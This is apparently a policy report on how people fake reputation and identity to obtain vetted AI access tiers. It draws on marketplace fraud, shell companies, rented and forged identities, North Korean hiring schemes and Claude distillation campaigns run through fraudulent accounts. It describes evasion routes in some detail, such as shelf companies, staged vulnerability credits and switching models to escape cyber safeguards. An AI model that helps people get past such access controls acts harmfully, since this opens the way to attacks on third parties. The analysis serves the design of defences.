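Xu and colleagues copied the task listings around the clock for two months in early 2014 and collected 219,165 tasks from 11,130 sellers. The listings did not show which Taobao shop was behind a task, so for one month the researchers accepted tasks by hand, wrote down the shop's name and dropped out before buying anything. They identified 4,109 shops this way and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar age and trade.

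The average commission was between 28 and 38 cents, depending on the website. A staged sale of physical goods with a tracking number cost the seller roughly 70 cents to $1.10 and added a point to the shop's score. Workers picked up a new task within five minutes on average.

Over four weeks, the median clothing shop that used these websites gained between 22 and 30 points, depending on its age, while the median comparison shop gained none. The fastest-growing quarter of shops using the websites gained at least 50 to 82 points, against 5 to 8 for the fastest quarter of the comparison group. The researchers concluded from these figures that staged sales raise a score about ten times faster. That ratio probably overstates the effect, because half of the comparison shops sold nothing all month and some may have been abandoned, whereas anyone who pays for fake sales is still trying to run a shop.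 But the method almost certainly worked, since every completed task added a point by design.

Taobao penalised 89 of the 4,109 shops, or 2.2%, by resetting their scores to zero or closing them. It may have caught more after the study ended.

In March 2014 one of the websites launched an express service. The seller handed over control of the shop, and the operator raised the shop's score by an agreed amount.

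| Points added | Fee | Promised time | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | $96 | 3 days | 38 cents |
| 1,001 | $384 | 7 days | 38 cents |
| 10,001 | $2,080 | 13 days | 21 cents |

Xu and colleagues identified 12 of the customers. Each received the points it had ordered within a day, although an honest shop might need a year or more to earn even the smallest package. Taobao reset two of the 12 to zero within ten days. Twelve shops are too few to give a reliable rate, but two in 12 is far higher than 2.2%, and sudden jumps are plausibly easier to spot than a steady trickle of staged sales.

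Honest new sellers could easily spend more to earn a reputation than cheats spent to fake one. *Losing to Win*, a study of a large random sample of Taobao sellers, found that reputation brought established sellers substantial benefits but did little for new ones at first. New sellers therefore accepted losses to build it, for example by holding sales. A new seller who cuts the price of a $10 shirt to $8 to win a customer gives up $2 to earn a reputation point that a rival can fake for about $1.

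Xu and colleagues observe that a staged sale differs from a real one only in whether the goods arrive. Taobao monitored accounts, locations, browsing and payment, but the websites had instructions for faking all of these. To confirm delivery, Taobao relied on a tracking number that the seller supplied. The researchers suggested that it work with shipping companies to identify fake numbers.

### Refunded reviews on Amazon

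*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) provides the best evidence on how a bought reputation affects a seller and what happens to it later. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Each reviewer bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

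To hide from Amazon, sellers gave reviewers search words and a photo instead of a link. Research assistants joined the groups, picked posts more or less at random and used the same clues to identify about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. They recorded the first and last recruiting post for each product so the researchers could see what happened before, during and after a campaign.

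Most of these products already had good ratings when the assistants first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them. The median product had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars, and only 94 of the 1,500 were in their first month on Amazon. Unobserved earlier campaigns may have raised some of those ratings.

A fake review costs the seller the product plus tax and fees, because the seller refunds the buyer's purchase price but receives it back through the sale. He et al. compare two products that both sell for $25, one that costs $15 to make and a better one that costs $20. In a category where Amazon takes 8%, a fake review costs about $19.40 for the cheaper product and $24.40 for the better one. A genuine sale earns $8 on the first and $3 on the second, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review for the cheaper product and 8.1 for the better one.

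A signal helps buyers tell good sellers from bad ones if it costs bad sellers more to send, but here sellers of worse products pay less to send it.

After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of about 4.5. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer but fell once the seller stopped recruiting.

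Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising during a campaign, so fake reviews may not explain all of the extra sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-four products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, and their sellers gained little from it. The researchers compared these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times. Their estimate implies that successful fake reviews made a product's sales-rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a lower number means more sales. The group of 74 is small, but the result held up when the researchers varied the purge dates and tested false ones.

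The study also suggests that the products promoted with fake reviews tended to be poor ones. The share of one-star reviews rose after the campaigns ended, whereas real customers should have kept rating good products highly. Among products that had been on Amazon for fewer than 60 days when they began recruiting, that share passed 20% within two months. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of these customers may have been trying to pull down an inflated average, but that would still mean they felt misled.

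Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study. It seems to have chosen fairly well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos, as one would expect of paid reviews. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the median campaign lasted only six days, so sellers had often already made money from the reviews by the time Amazon deleted them. The products also kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

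Fines could change this calculation. A US rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and payment for positive ones, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. For a seller who pays $19.40 for a fake review, even a one in 1,000 chance of the maximum fine would more than triple the expected cost. But enforcement is at an early stage. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission took its first step in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The government has since sued Premium Home Service for civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy.

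The threat of a fine is weaker for sellers abroad. He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those led to sellers in China, where an American regulator would have trouble collecting. The marketplace measurements predate the rule, so they cannot show whether it has reduced fake reviews.

### Buying someone else's name

A seller can get a good reputation without earning it by taking over a business that already has one. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes hands. He showed that people will always trade names in such a market, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

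Suppose customers pay in advance, and pay $100 to a firm with a good name but $60 to an unknown one. Whoever owns the good name collects an extra $40 on the next job even if they do it badly, so incompetent buyers will bid for it too. A competent buyer may want it less, because good work would soon earn them a good name of their own.

Customers who know that names are sold will trust every good name a little less, including those that never changed hands. Names still remain somewhat informative. In a later version of the model, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who plans to sell still has a reason to do good work beforehand (Tadelis, 2001, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*).

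The same trade could get around the checks on a security testing firm. Somebody who buys a two-year-old firm gets its registration date, past test reports, satisfied clients and perhaps its accreditation. If the company register lists owners, a provider can check whether they have changed. A change of control is harder to notice when the owner stays the same, as in Taobao's express service, where sellers handed over their shops for a few days.

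Evidence tied to a person transfers less easily, because a tester who leaves after the sale takes her certificates and published research with her. So at renewal, a provider could ask whether the people whose qualifications supported the original application still work at the firm.

### Which signals an AI provider can rely on

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promotes users for good usage, so padding an account's history is not enough to reach a vetted tier. But OpenAI may still consider that history, and Anthropic accepts vulnerability credits and client references from firms that want Red Team Access. A provider can judge each of these signals by whether it is easier to fake than to earn.

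Account age fails as a trust signal because attackers can buy aged accounts cheaply. The websites that staged Taobao sales sold buyer accounts to their workers for 20 to 50 cents each, depending on age and purchase history.

Spending is a better signal because an AI provider keeps what its customers pay. The land seller on eBay lost so little because he was giving away worthless items, and the Taobao sellers got most of their deposits back. But an AI customer gets model use in return, which an attacker can resell. An attacker who spends $1,000 on model use and resells it for $600 has bought a $1,000 payment record for $400. An honest business gets its money's worth, so the record costs it nothing extra. Requiring spending therefore makes it expensive to farm hundreds of accounts, but a payment record is weak evidence of any one customer's intentions, and an attacker with a stolen card could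 fake one for much less.

Harmless requests are cheap to produce in bulk. If an ordinary request costs one cent, a script can build a record of 2,000 for $20. A provider might look for signs of real work, such as a project that develops over several weeks, but attackers can imitate those signs once they know what the provider checks. On each of the five Taobao websites, at least 74% of tasks included instructions to copy some habit of real shoppers, for commissions of around 30 cents.

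Public research credits pass the test much more often, because somebody normally has to find a real flaw and the software's maintainers have good reason to check it. Credits for flaws in obscure software are easier to fake. An attacker could publish a small program with a deliberate flaw and have an accomplice report it, which would be the research equivalent of a penny sale. If the catalogue accepted the report, earning the credit would take only an afternoon. An attacker could also pay a real researcher to let him report her discovery as his own. A reviewer can deal with the first trick by asking who uses the software, and with the second by asking the applicant to explain how he found the flaw.

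Even a real credit proves skill, not honesty. A capable criminal can earn one the same way anyone else does, and AI models that are good at finding flaws will make it easier for less capable criminals to do so.

Client references vary the most in how hard they are to fake. A new firm may need months to win a real client, but front companies can write references for each other in minutes. A redacted contract or test report has the same weakness as the tracking number on Taobao, because the applicant supplies it, and the redactions may hide what a reviewer needs to check. A reference becomes hard to fake if the provider contacts an established client directly, because that client would have to lie for the firm and risk its own reputation.

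### What a provider sees that a marketplace cannot

A marketplace score adds up reports from thousands of strangers, but an AI provider sees every request itself, so a user cannot invent a transaction or pay a stranger to describe one favourably. A provider can also give 2,000 trivial questions no weight, whereas eBay's score counted a one-penny sale as much as a car sale.

Marketplaces have an advantage of their own because deceived buyers complain. Amazon customers who bought an overrated product left one-star reviews within weeks, while an AI provider seldom hears from the victim of an exploit.

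Seeing requests directly helps a provider judge what users do after approval, but it does little to verify the claims that got them approved. When Anthropic's reviewers read a small firm's client reference, they are in much the same position as Taobao was. However, Taobao had millions of sellers and could not follow every parcel, while a provider that admits a few thousand organisations can phone a client for each one that relies on a reference. At half an hour per call, 2,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work.

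## What identity checks stop and what they miss

A client can confirm by phone that a testing firm did good work, but not that the person applying for access is who they claim to be. AI providers therefore check applicants' identities, much as banks check new customers. The evidence on how well such checks work comes from banks, government websites, company formation agents and employers, not from vetted AI tiers.

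### What each step establishes

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard, divide an identity check into three steps. Resolution picks out one person from everyone who might fit the claimed details. Validation confirms that the identity document is genuine and its details are accurate. Verification confirms that the document belongs to the applicant, usually by comparing a selfie with the photo on it.

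*Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, gives the example of a man named John Smith. His address and date of birth distinguish him from thousands of other John Smiths, and an inspection of his driver's licence shows that it is real. Unless a selfie is also required, anyone who found his wallet could pass both checks.

Providers often ask for a live selfie so that software can look for signs of a real face rather than a photograph, mask or recorded video. Banks also check the customer's name against watchlists, such as sanctions lists.

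A check on an organisation has to establish that it exists, who controls it, and whether the applicant may act for it. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for a legal name and address, and may also request a registration number, official documents and proof of the applicant's authority. It may compare these with official registers and run compliance or risk screening. Anthropic asks for similar company details and the applicant's photo ID, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Neither page mentions asking who owns the business, though OpenAI's risk screening might cover ownership.

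| Step | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A government issued it, with these details | The applicant stole or borrowed it |
| Live selfie | A real person is in front of the camera | It could be anybody |
| Face match | That person looks like the photo | They are acting for someone else |
| Watchlist | The name is not on the lists | The applicant has never been caught, or uses another name |
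| Registration | The company is in an official register | It does no business |
| Ownership | Who controls the company on paper | The named owner is a stand-in |
| Authority | The applicant may act for the company | The company itself is a front |

None of these steps shows what the applicant intends to do or who will use the account later. NIST's guidelines explicitly do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service. Their table of threats includes forged documents, stolen identities, fake video and people tricked into completing a check for a criminal, but not people who do so willingly. That omission is understandable, because the check has still correctly matched the person in front of the camera to the passport.

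Identity checks are better at limiting numbers. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation and may block people who attempt more. Under that rule, someone who wants to verify ten front companies needs ten people to show their faces.

### Forged and synthetic identities

A forger can alter a real document, invent a whole person, or combine real and invented details into a "synthetic" identity. AI has made the pictures for these forgeries much easier to produce, and officials have since issued warnings.

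FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, reported that banks had described suspected deepfakes more often since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that appeared to be AI-made and laundered money from other frauds through those accounts. Banks often caught the fakes only when they reviewed a customer's documents again, after the fakes had passed the original check.

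FATF, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (December 2025) that criminals in one jurisdiction merged details from stolen identity documents with their own. They used these hybrid identities to open bank accounts and get past face recognition. The identities presumably worked because they combined a real person's details with the face of whoever was holding the phone.

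Government checks have failed too. Cruz Cain testified that suspected fraudulent accounts got through the identity checks at Login.gov, which Americans use to reach federal services. Its anti-fraud team investigated all of these accounts and found signs of fraud. The testimony gives no number, so it shows that people can beat such a check but not how often.

The accounts had passed identity checks at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels. NIST designed that level to stop basic forgery. Only the top level, where the applicant meets a trained agent in person, is meant to stop more advanced forgery. An AI provider that checks people through their phones can't reach the top level, however good its software is.

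It is hard to tell how common synthetic identities are. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud is growing* reports that US financial institutions linked $182 million of suspicious activity to them in 2021. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* puts all identity-related suspicious activity reported that year at $212 billion, so the synthetic share was less than a tenth of 1%. Yet the Biometric Update article also repeats an estimate that synthetic identities account for more than 80% of new-account fraud.

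Part of the gap arises because the $212 billion includes stolen passwords, forged cheques and other fraud that has little to do with opening accounts. Banks probably also miss many synthetic customers, because there is no impersonated person to report the fraud and an unpaid loan looks like any other bad debt. The Federal Reserve cites a report that this kind of fraud grew eight-fold worldwide between 2024 and 2025. An increase is believable, but without a reliable starting figure, a provider can't use the growth rate to estimate how many of its applicants are fake.

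The supply of forgeries is better documented. In February 2026 a Ukrainian man pleaded guilty to running OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake identity documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers generated at least 10,000 images between 2021 and 2024, including passports of about 56 countries besides the United States. They could order up to 1,000 at a time.

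Someone who submits forged documents in bulk can get accounts even if a check catches most of them. If it catches 95% of forgeries, for example, someone who submits 1,000 still gets 50 accounts, unless the provider notices that many of the applications share a phone, an address or a face.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse scans, screenshots and photocopies, and require the applicant to hold the original document. That rule should stop an applicant who has bought only an image of a document, provided the software can distinguish the image from an original. It will do less against a good physical forgery.

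Forgers also try to avoid live camera checks. FinCEN warns that some customers claim repeated technical problems during a live check and ask to continue by another method. OpenAI prevents this by not letting its staff override a verification result. The rule also hurts honest people whose genuine documents fail for technical reasons, since they can't ask a human to review them. Anthropic does offer human help once applicants have used up their attempts, which is kinder to honest applicants but gives forgers a chance to persuade staff.

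### A forged company

In October 2025, Resistant AI, a company that sells fraud detection, reported buying a verified business account at a financial platform it did not name (Indra, 2025, *We bought a verified bank account online. Financial institutions should be terrified*). The company said it chose an unremarkable seller on Telegram and paid half the price in advance. A few hours later, the seller transferred the account's phone number, login and email address. The package also included the documents used to open the account, among them a director's ID, a company certificate and tax papers.

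The platform had accepted a company that didn't exist. All the company's documents were fake, and it was not in the business register where it should have been listed.

A search of the register would have caught this, so the purchase shows that some businesses do their checks badly, not that the checks don't work. If an AI provider looked up every registration number, the same seller would have to find a real company.

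Resistant AI also counted more than 150,000 offers of verified accounts in 55 Telegram channels over one month, involving over 3,000 companies. The average price was around $350. Resistant AI sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in making this market look large, and some of the offers may be repeats or scams. The completed purchase is much stronger evidence, though it involved only one account, which was not an AI account.

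### Stolen identities

The face match is mainly meant to stop a thief who has only a victim's personal details. That thief would have to forge a face, find a provider that doesn't require a selfie, or wait until the victim has passed the check and then take over the account.

FinCEN estimated that criminals pretended to be somebody else in 69% of identity-related reports involving financial institutions in 2021. They used stolen credentials to get into a real customer's account in 18%, and exploited weak or missing verification in 13%. The reports describe suspected activity, and some are counted more than once. FinCEN also found that stolen credentials caused a disproportionately large share of the financial harm, which makes sense because an established customer's account already has money in it.

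A vetted AI account attracts thieves for the same reason. Its owner has already shown a passport and described their work, so a thief who gets in has the owner's access without passing those checks. OpenAI's physical security keys and Anthropic's phishing-resistant sign-in therefore protect against identity fraud as much as the passport check does.

Victims of identity theft can also help detect it. NIST requires services that follow its guidelines to notify a confirmed address once somebody passes an identity check, so a person who never applied can report the fraud. When identity laundering relies on paying the owner rather than stealing the identity, the owner has little reason to report it.

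### Identities rented from willing people

World, which launched as Worldcoin, tried to make identities almost impossible to fake. It scans a person's iris with a purpose-built device and issues a digital credential showing that the holder is a human who has not registered before.

In May 2023, CoinDesk and other news outlets reported that sellers in China were offering these registrations for as little as $30. The people scanned often came from poorer countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Worldcoin acknowledged that people were being paid to register and have the credential sent to someone else's phone. The scanner had correctly identified a new person each time, so nobody had to fool it.

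Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their identities. The iris trade suggests that some will do it for $30, but this probably understates the price of a passport check. A registration bought in 2023 mainly gave its holder some cryptocurrency, while a passport used to verify an account that later hacked a bank could lead the police to the passport's owner. A lender who understood that risk would want more money, but recruiters have good reason not to explain it.

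World later added a check that compares the user's face with the picture taken at registration. A provider could similarly ask vetted users for a new selfie at unpredictable times. The lender would then have to be available whenever the provider asked, which would make renting more expensive and less reliable but wouldn't end it. The checks would interrupt honest users just as often.

Rented identities are common in banking. In 2021, FinCEN counted about 154,000 reports of laundering through third parties, such as straw men who let criminals hide behind their genuine credentials, compared with about 222,000 reports of identity theft. Not all of the third parties were willing, since criminals had deceived some of them.

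OpenAI lets each person verify only once, so anyone who lends their identity may be unable to get access themselves later. That would be a serious loss for a security researcher, but no loss for a student who has never wanted to test a network.

### Companies as fronts

Criminals can also hide behind a company that legally exists. A shell company has no real business, and if nobody recorded who owns it, investigators who find its name in a fraud may be unable to trace the owner. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for customers should therefore collect proof of identity.

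In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms complied. They posed as 21 invented customers and asked by email for a company that nobody could trace to them. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in about 180 countries, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment by the research network EGAP.

Every email asked for anonymity, but the researchers randomly varied who was asking and what else they wrote:

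- Some customers came from countries with little corruption and gave no cause for alarm.
- Some looked like corrupt officials, with work in government procurement in a country known for bribery.
- Some looked like possible terrorist financiers, with links to charities and countries that banks treat as high-risk.
- Some mentioned the international rules, the penalties for breaking them, or the customer's wish to behave properly.
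- Some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules generally made little difference. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were somewhat less likely to answer customers who looked corrupt, but those that answered were no stricter with them.

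These rates cover only the firms that replied. Some of the many that didn't were probably refusing, so the share of all firms willing to break the rules was lower. The researchers also didn't buy any companies, and a firm that seemed lax in its first email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Even so, a criminal needs only one willing firm and can keep sending emails until he finds it.

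In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues found that, among 1,639 of the firms, those in rich OECD countries complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded when the email invoked international law. Richer countries have pressured tax havens for decades, which may explain the difference. An AI provider that trusts an American company's registration more than a Caribbean one's could be looking for fronts in the wrong country.

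Governments have tightened the rules since then, although unevenly:

- **United States.** A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, was going to make most companies report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even under the original plan, the database was meant for police, regulators and banks, so an AI provider could not have searched it.
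- **United Kingdom.** Companies have had to name the people who control them in a public register since 2016. In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and those controllers to verify their identities as well.
- **European Union.** Member states had to open their ownership registers to the public, but the EU's highest court struck down general public access in November 2022.

Regulations may not change what firms do. Findley and colleagues repeated their emails in 2020 and 2021, sending more than 12,000 across both rounds, and compared the answers with data on how each country's regulations had changed. Findley (2022) reports that, in the initial results, the two corresponded in some important areas. This is mildly encouraging, but this work predates the largest recent changes in the United States and Britain.

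An ownership register still lists only the owners a company names. Britain's new check can confirm that a named owner exists and has a passport, but a retired neighbour paid £200 to sign the forms would also pass.

An attacker who uses a front company also has to get past an ID check, because Anthropic asks for photo ID from whoever applies on the company's behalf. He can use his own identity, forge one or pay to use someone else's. The company does add a second layer between him and the account, and it makes him eligible for tiers that individuals can't enter.

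### How North Korean workers passed employers' checks

Hiring provides the best evidence that people can get a false identity past a careful check and keep using it for months. The US government says that North Korea has sent thousands of programmers to work remotely for foreign companies under other people's names, and that their pay helps fund its weapons programmes. US prosecutors have described in some detail how the programmers got the jobs.

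In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said she had helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies with the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The employers sent laptops to addresses they believed were their new employees' homes. Chapman kept many of the laptops running in her own home, and the workers controlled them from abroad so that they appeared to be working in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

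Minh Vong, of Maryland, let people overseas work under his own identity. Between 2021 and 2024, at least 13 American companies hired him and paid him more than $970,000 for programming that those people did. One employer, a technology company in Virginia, verified him on a video call, where he appeared himself and held up his genuine driver's licence and US passport. The company assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a man in China did the work. Vong received a 15-month sentence in December 2025.

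Others supplied identities in bulk. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced the sentencing of a Ukrainian man over a laptop scheme that earned money for North Korean workers. Prosecutors had earlier said he managed as many as 871 false or borrowed identities and rented out accounts on freelance hiring sites.

Court cases show only the schemes that investigators found. They don't show how many North Korean applicants employers turned away, so nobody can use them to calculate how often employers' checks fail. But an employer interviews people, sends them equipment, and sees their work every day, and an AI provider has none of these advantages. If a company could employ Vong without noticing that somebody else was doing the job, a provider that sees one selfie is unlikely to do better.

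The cases also affect vetted tiers more directly, because providers rely on an approved employer to know the colleagues it adds. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers, but a check on a stolen identity returns the victim's record. A worker hired under a false name could therefore join a real company's security team and get its tier of access without the provider seeing the worker's face.

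Anthropic requires Red Team users to work on devices the organisation controls, which is meant to keep access within the team. This would not have helped against these schemes, because the laptops belonged to the employers. Requiring workers to collect the laptop in person, or to sign in with a key handed over at the office, would have made the schemes much harder for the North Korean workers. Fully remote companies would find this inconvenient, but they could limit it to the few employees who need the tier.

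### Does KYC work?

Critics of know-your-customer rules point to how little criminal money the authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, who studies how well these policies work, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering controls intercept less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost businesses over a hundred times more than the authorities recover.

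Both figures depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money. Governments also keep poor records of what their controls achieve. GAO recommended that the US Justice Department work with other agencies to develop a way to produce government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations. Until such data exist, nobody can say with much confidence how many convictions result from the millions of reports that banks file.

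Prices offer some evidence that KYC checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive. An American phone verification costs about 26 cents, while Resistant AI found an average price of $350 for an account that had passed a company's identity checks. Some of the difference reflects the value of a bank account to a fraudster rather than the cost of beating the check. But if the checks did nothing, sellers would open accounts themselves, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of a phone number.

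KYC also leaves evidence. Vong's employer had taken a screenshot of him holding up his documents. When a rented account causes harm, the provider can give the police the name and face of the person who rented it out, and that person knows who paid them. An account opened with a throwaway email address provides no such lead. Acting on evidence is slow, though. OnlyFake sold documents for about three years before it stopped, and its operator pleaded guilty about two years after that.

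The share of criminal money recovered is a poor guide to what identity checks would do for AI access, because it leaves out everyone the checks keep away. Suppose 1,000 people want a vetted account to attack somebody. An identity check discourages 600 who won't show their faces, catches 200 with forged documents, and lets 200 through. If the police recover no money from those 200, the recovery rate is zero, even though the check kept out 80% of the would-be attackers.

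Launderers also have unusually many alternatives. A gang that one bank turns away can try thousands of others, or use cash, property or cryptocurrency. The money is worth the same wherever it ends up, so a check that only moves it to another bank does almost no good. An attacker who wants a particular model's help has fewer alternatives. He can try a rival provider or run a weaker downloaded model, but each may be worse at the job, and a check does some good if it moves him to a weaker tool.

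In other ways, bank KYC may make identity checks for AI access look more promising than they are. Laundering takes time and leaves a trail of payments, so a bank that fails to spot a criminal when he opens an account has months to notice him, and a court can freeze what remains in the account. An attacker who needs one exploit from an AI model may get it within an hour. Banks are also legally required to check their customers, and regulators fine them if they fail to, whereas AI providers mostly set their own standards for vetted tiers.

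Identity checks also burden some honest researchers, such as those who live in countries whose documents a provider doesn't accept, have no current photo ID, or have good reasons not to give a company a picture of their face. For this reason, NIST recommends accepting several kinds of evidence, but it requires each route to give comparable assurance overall. If the route for people without passports were easier, criminals would use it.

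Identity checks seem worth having for the tiers that unlock working exploits. They turn a cheap, anonymous purchase into one that costs hundreds of dollars and usually involves a real person who can talk to the police. They are much less useful for showing that a particular user is safe, so a passport is not a good reason for a provider to relax its monitoring.

### What a one-year-old registration adds

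Anthropic requires some small testing firms to have a business registration at least one year old. The rule seems sensible, since older firms are more likely to be real businesses, but someone can meet it within a day by buying a "shelf company", which a company formation agent registered years ago and left unused so that a buyer can look established. Agents sell these openly, typically for several hundred to a few thousand dollars.

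The rule still catches people who form a company for the purpose and don't think of buying an older one, and it makes a ban more expensive to escape. Suppose a new company costs $150 to register and a shelf company costs $1,500. If Anthropic removed a firm from the programme, the rule would raise the cost of returning immediately under a new name from $150 to $1,500, though the firm could avoid the extra cost by waiting a year. That increase would hardly deter anyone expecting to make $50,000 from an attack.

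The age rule is also only one of four requirements for these firms. The requirement for two certified testers is probably the hardest to fake, because people have to pass an exam to be certified. The testers' certificates provide most of the protection on this route, and the company's age adds little once a provider has checked them properly.

A firm with a recent vulnerability credit is exempt from the age rule, so the rule mostly delays competent new firms that have done only private work for clients.

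Anthropic could improve on the same idea by asking how long the current owners have controlled the company. Britain's public register shows when control changed and whether the company filed dormant accounts, so a reviewer could identify most shelf companies within minutes. Delaware, where many American companies register, does not publish their owners, so the applicant would have to supply tax returns or bank letters covering the year. These are easier to forge than a public record, but forging them is a crime that an applicant using a shelf company would not otherwise have to commit.

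Anthropic could also ask both certified testers to pass the identity check, since its published instructions require ID only from the person applying. The reviewer could then confirm the certificates with the bodies that issued them. An attacker would need to recruit two qualified people willing to link their real identities to the firm and risk their careers if it were exposed as a front.

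## The trade in AI accounts

Most people who want an AI account under a false name want an ordinary one, which they can buy in a large market without recruiting certified testers. AI providers have published data on this trade from their own systems, outside researchers have measured parts of it, and one policy researcher has talked informally to people who know it. Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary accounts, though some of it is closely related to the vetted tiers.

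### Campaigns to copy Claude

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do it with Claude. Distillation takes an enormous number of answers, so anyone doing it in secret needs many accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through proxy resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests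 to hide it.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A farmed account can therefore give access to models released after the farmer opened it. Requiring separate approval for a new model, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, prevents farmers from carrying their access over.

Anthropic also said that people had set up fraudulent accounts most often through education accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes. It gave no figures for each route. It also did not explain what the security programmes offered, so it is unclear whether any of these accounts had looser safeguards. But impostors had evidently passed as students, researchers or founders, and Anthropic tightened verification on all three routes.

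The campaigns continued. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further distillation to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
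| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool.

The campaigns also differed in how heavily they used each account. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. If it spread them evenly across its 5,380 accounts, each account sent about six requests a day. A daily limit on each account would have hampered Alibaba, but an account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary user's.

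All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can fully check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported the day after the February announcement that none of the three companies had issued a statement. China's Ministry of Commerce responded after American officials made similar accusations against Moonshot in the summer. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

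OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had suffered distillation attacks, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning about distillation, described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). These reports make it likely that the campaigns are real, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts, because the agencies may have relied partly on the US companies' data.

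The counts are probably too low. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The operators would have needed to average about 2.2 million exchanges a day after June 5 to reach the later total of 151 million by the end of July. That is possible, given a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed.

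Distillers mostly wanted answers about coding and reasoning, which Claude gives to ordinary users, so they had little reason to seek a vetted tier. Zhipu was an exception. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Attackers may leave vetted tiers alone simply because they can get what they want more easily elsewhere.

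### Where resellers get their accounts

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the reseller market in a 2026 article for ChinaTalk. Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". Customers pay through WeChat or Alipay and change one setting so their software sends requests to the reseller instead of Anthropic.

Several kinds of business supply the resellers:

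- **Account merchants** register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones.
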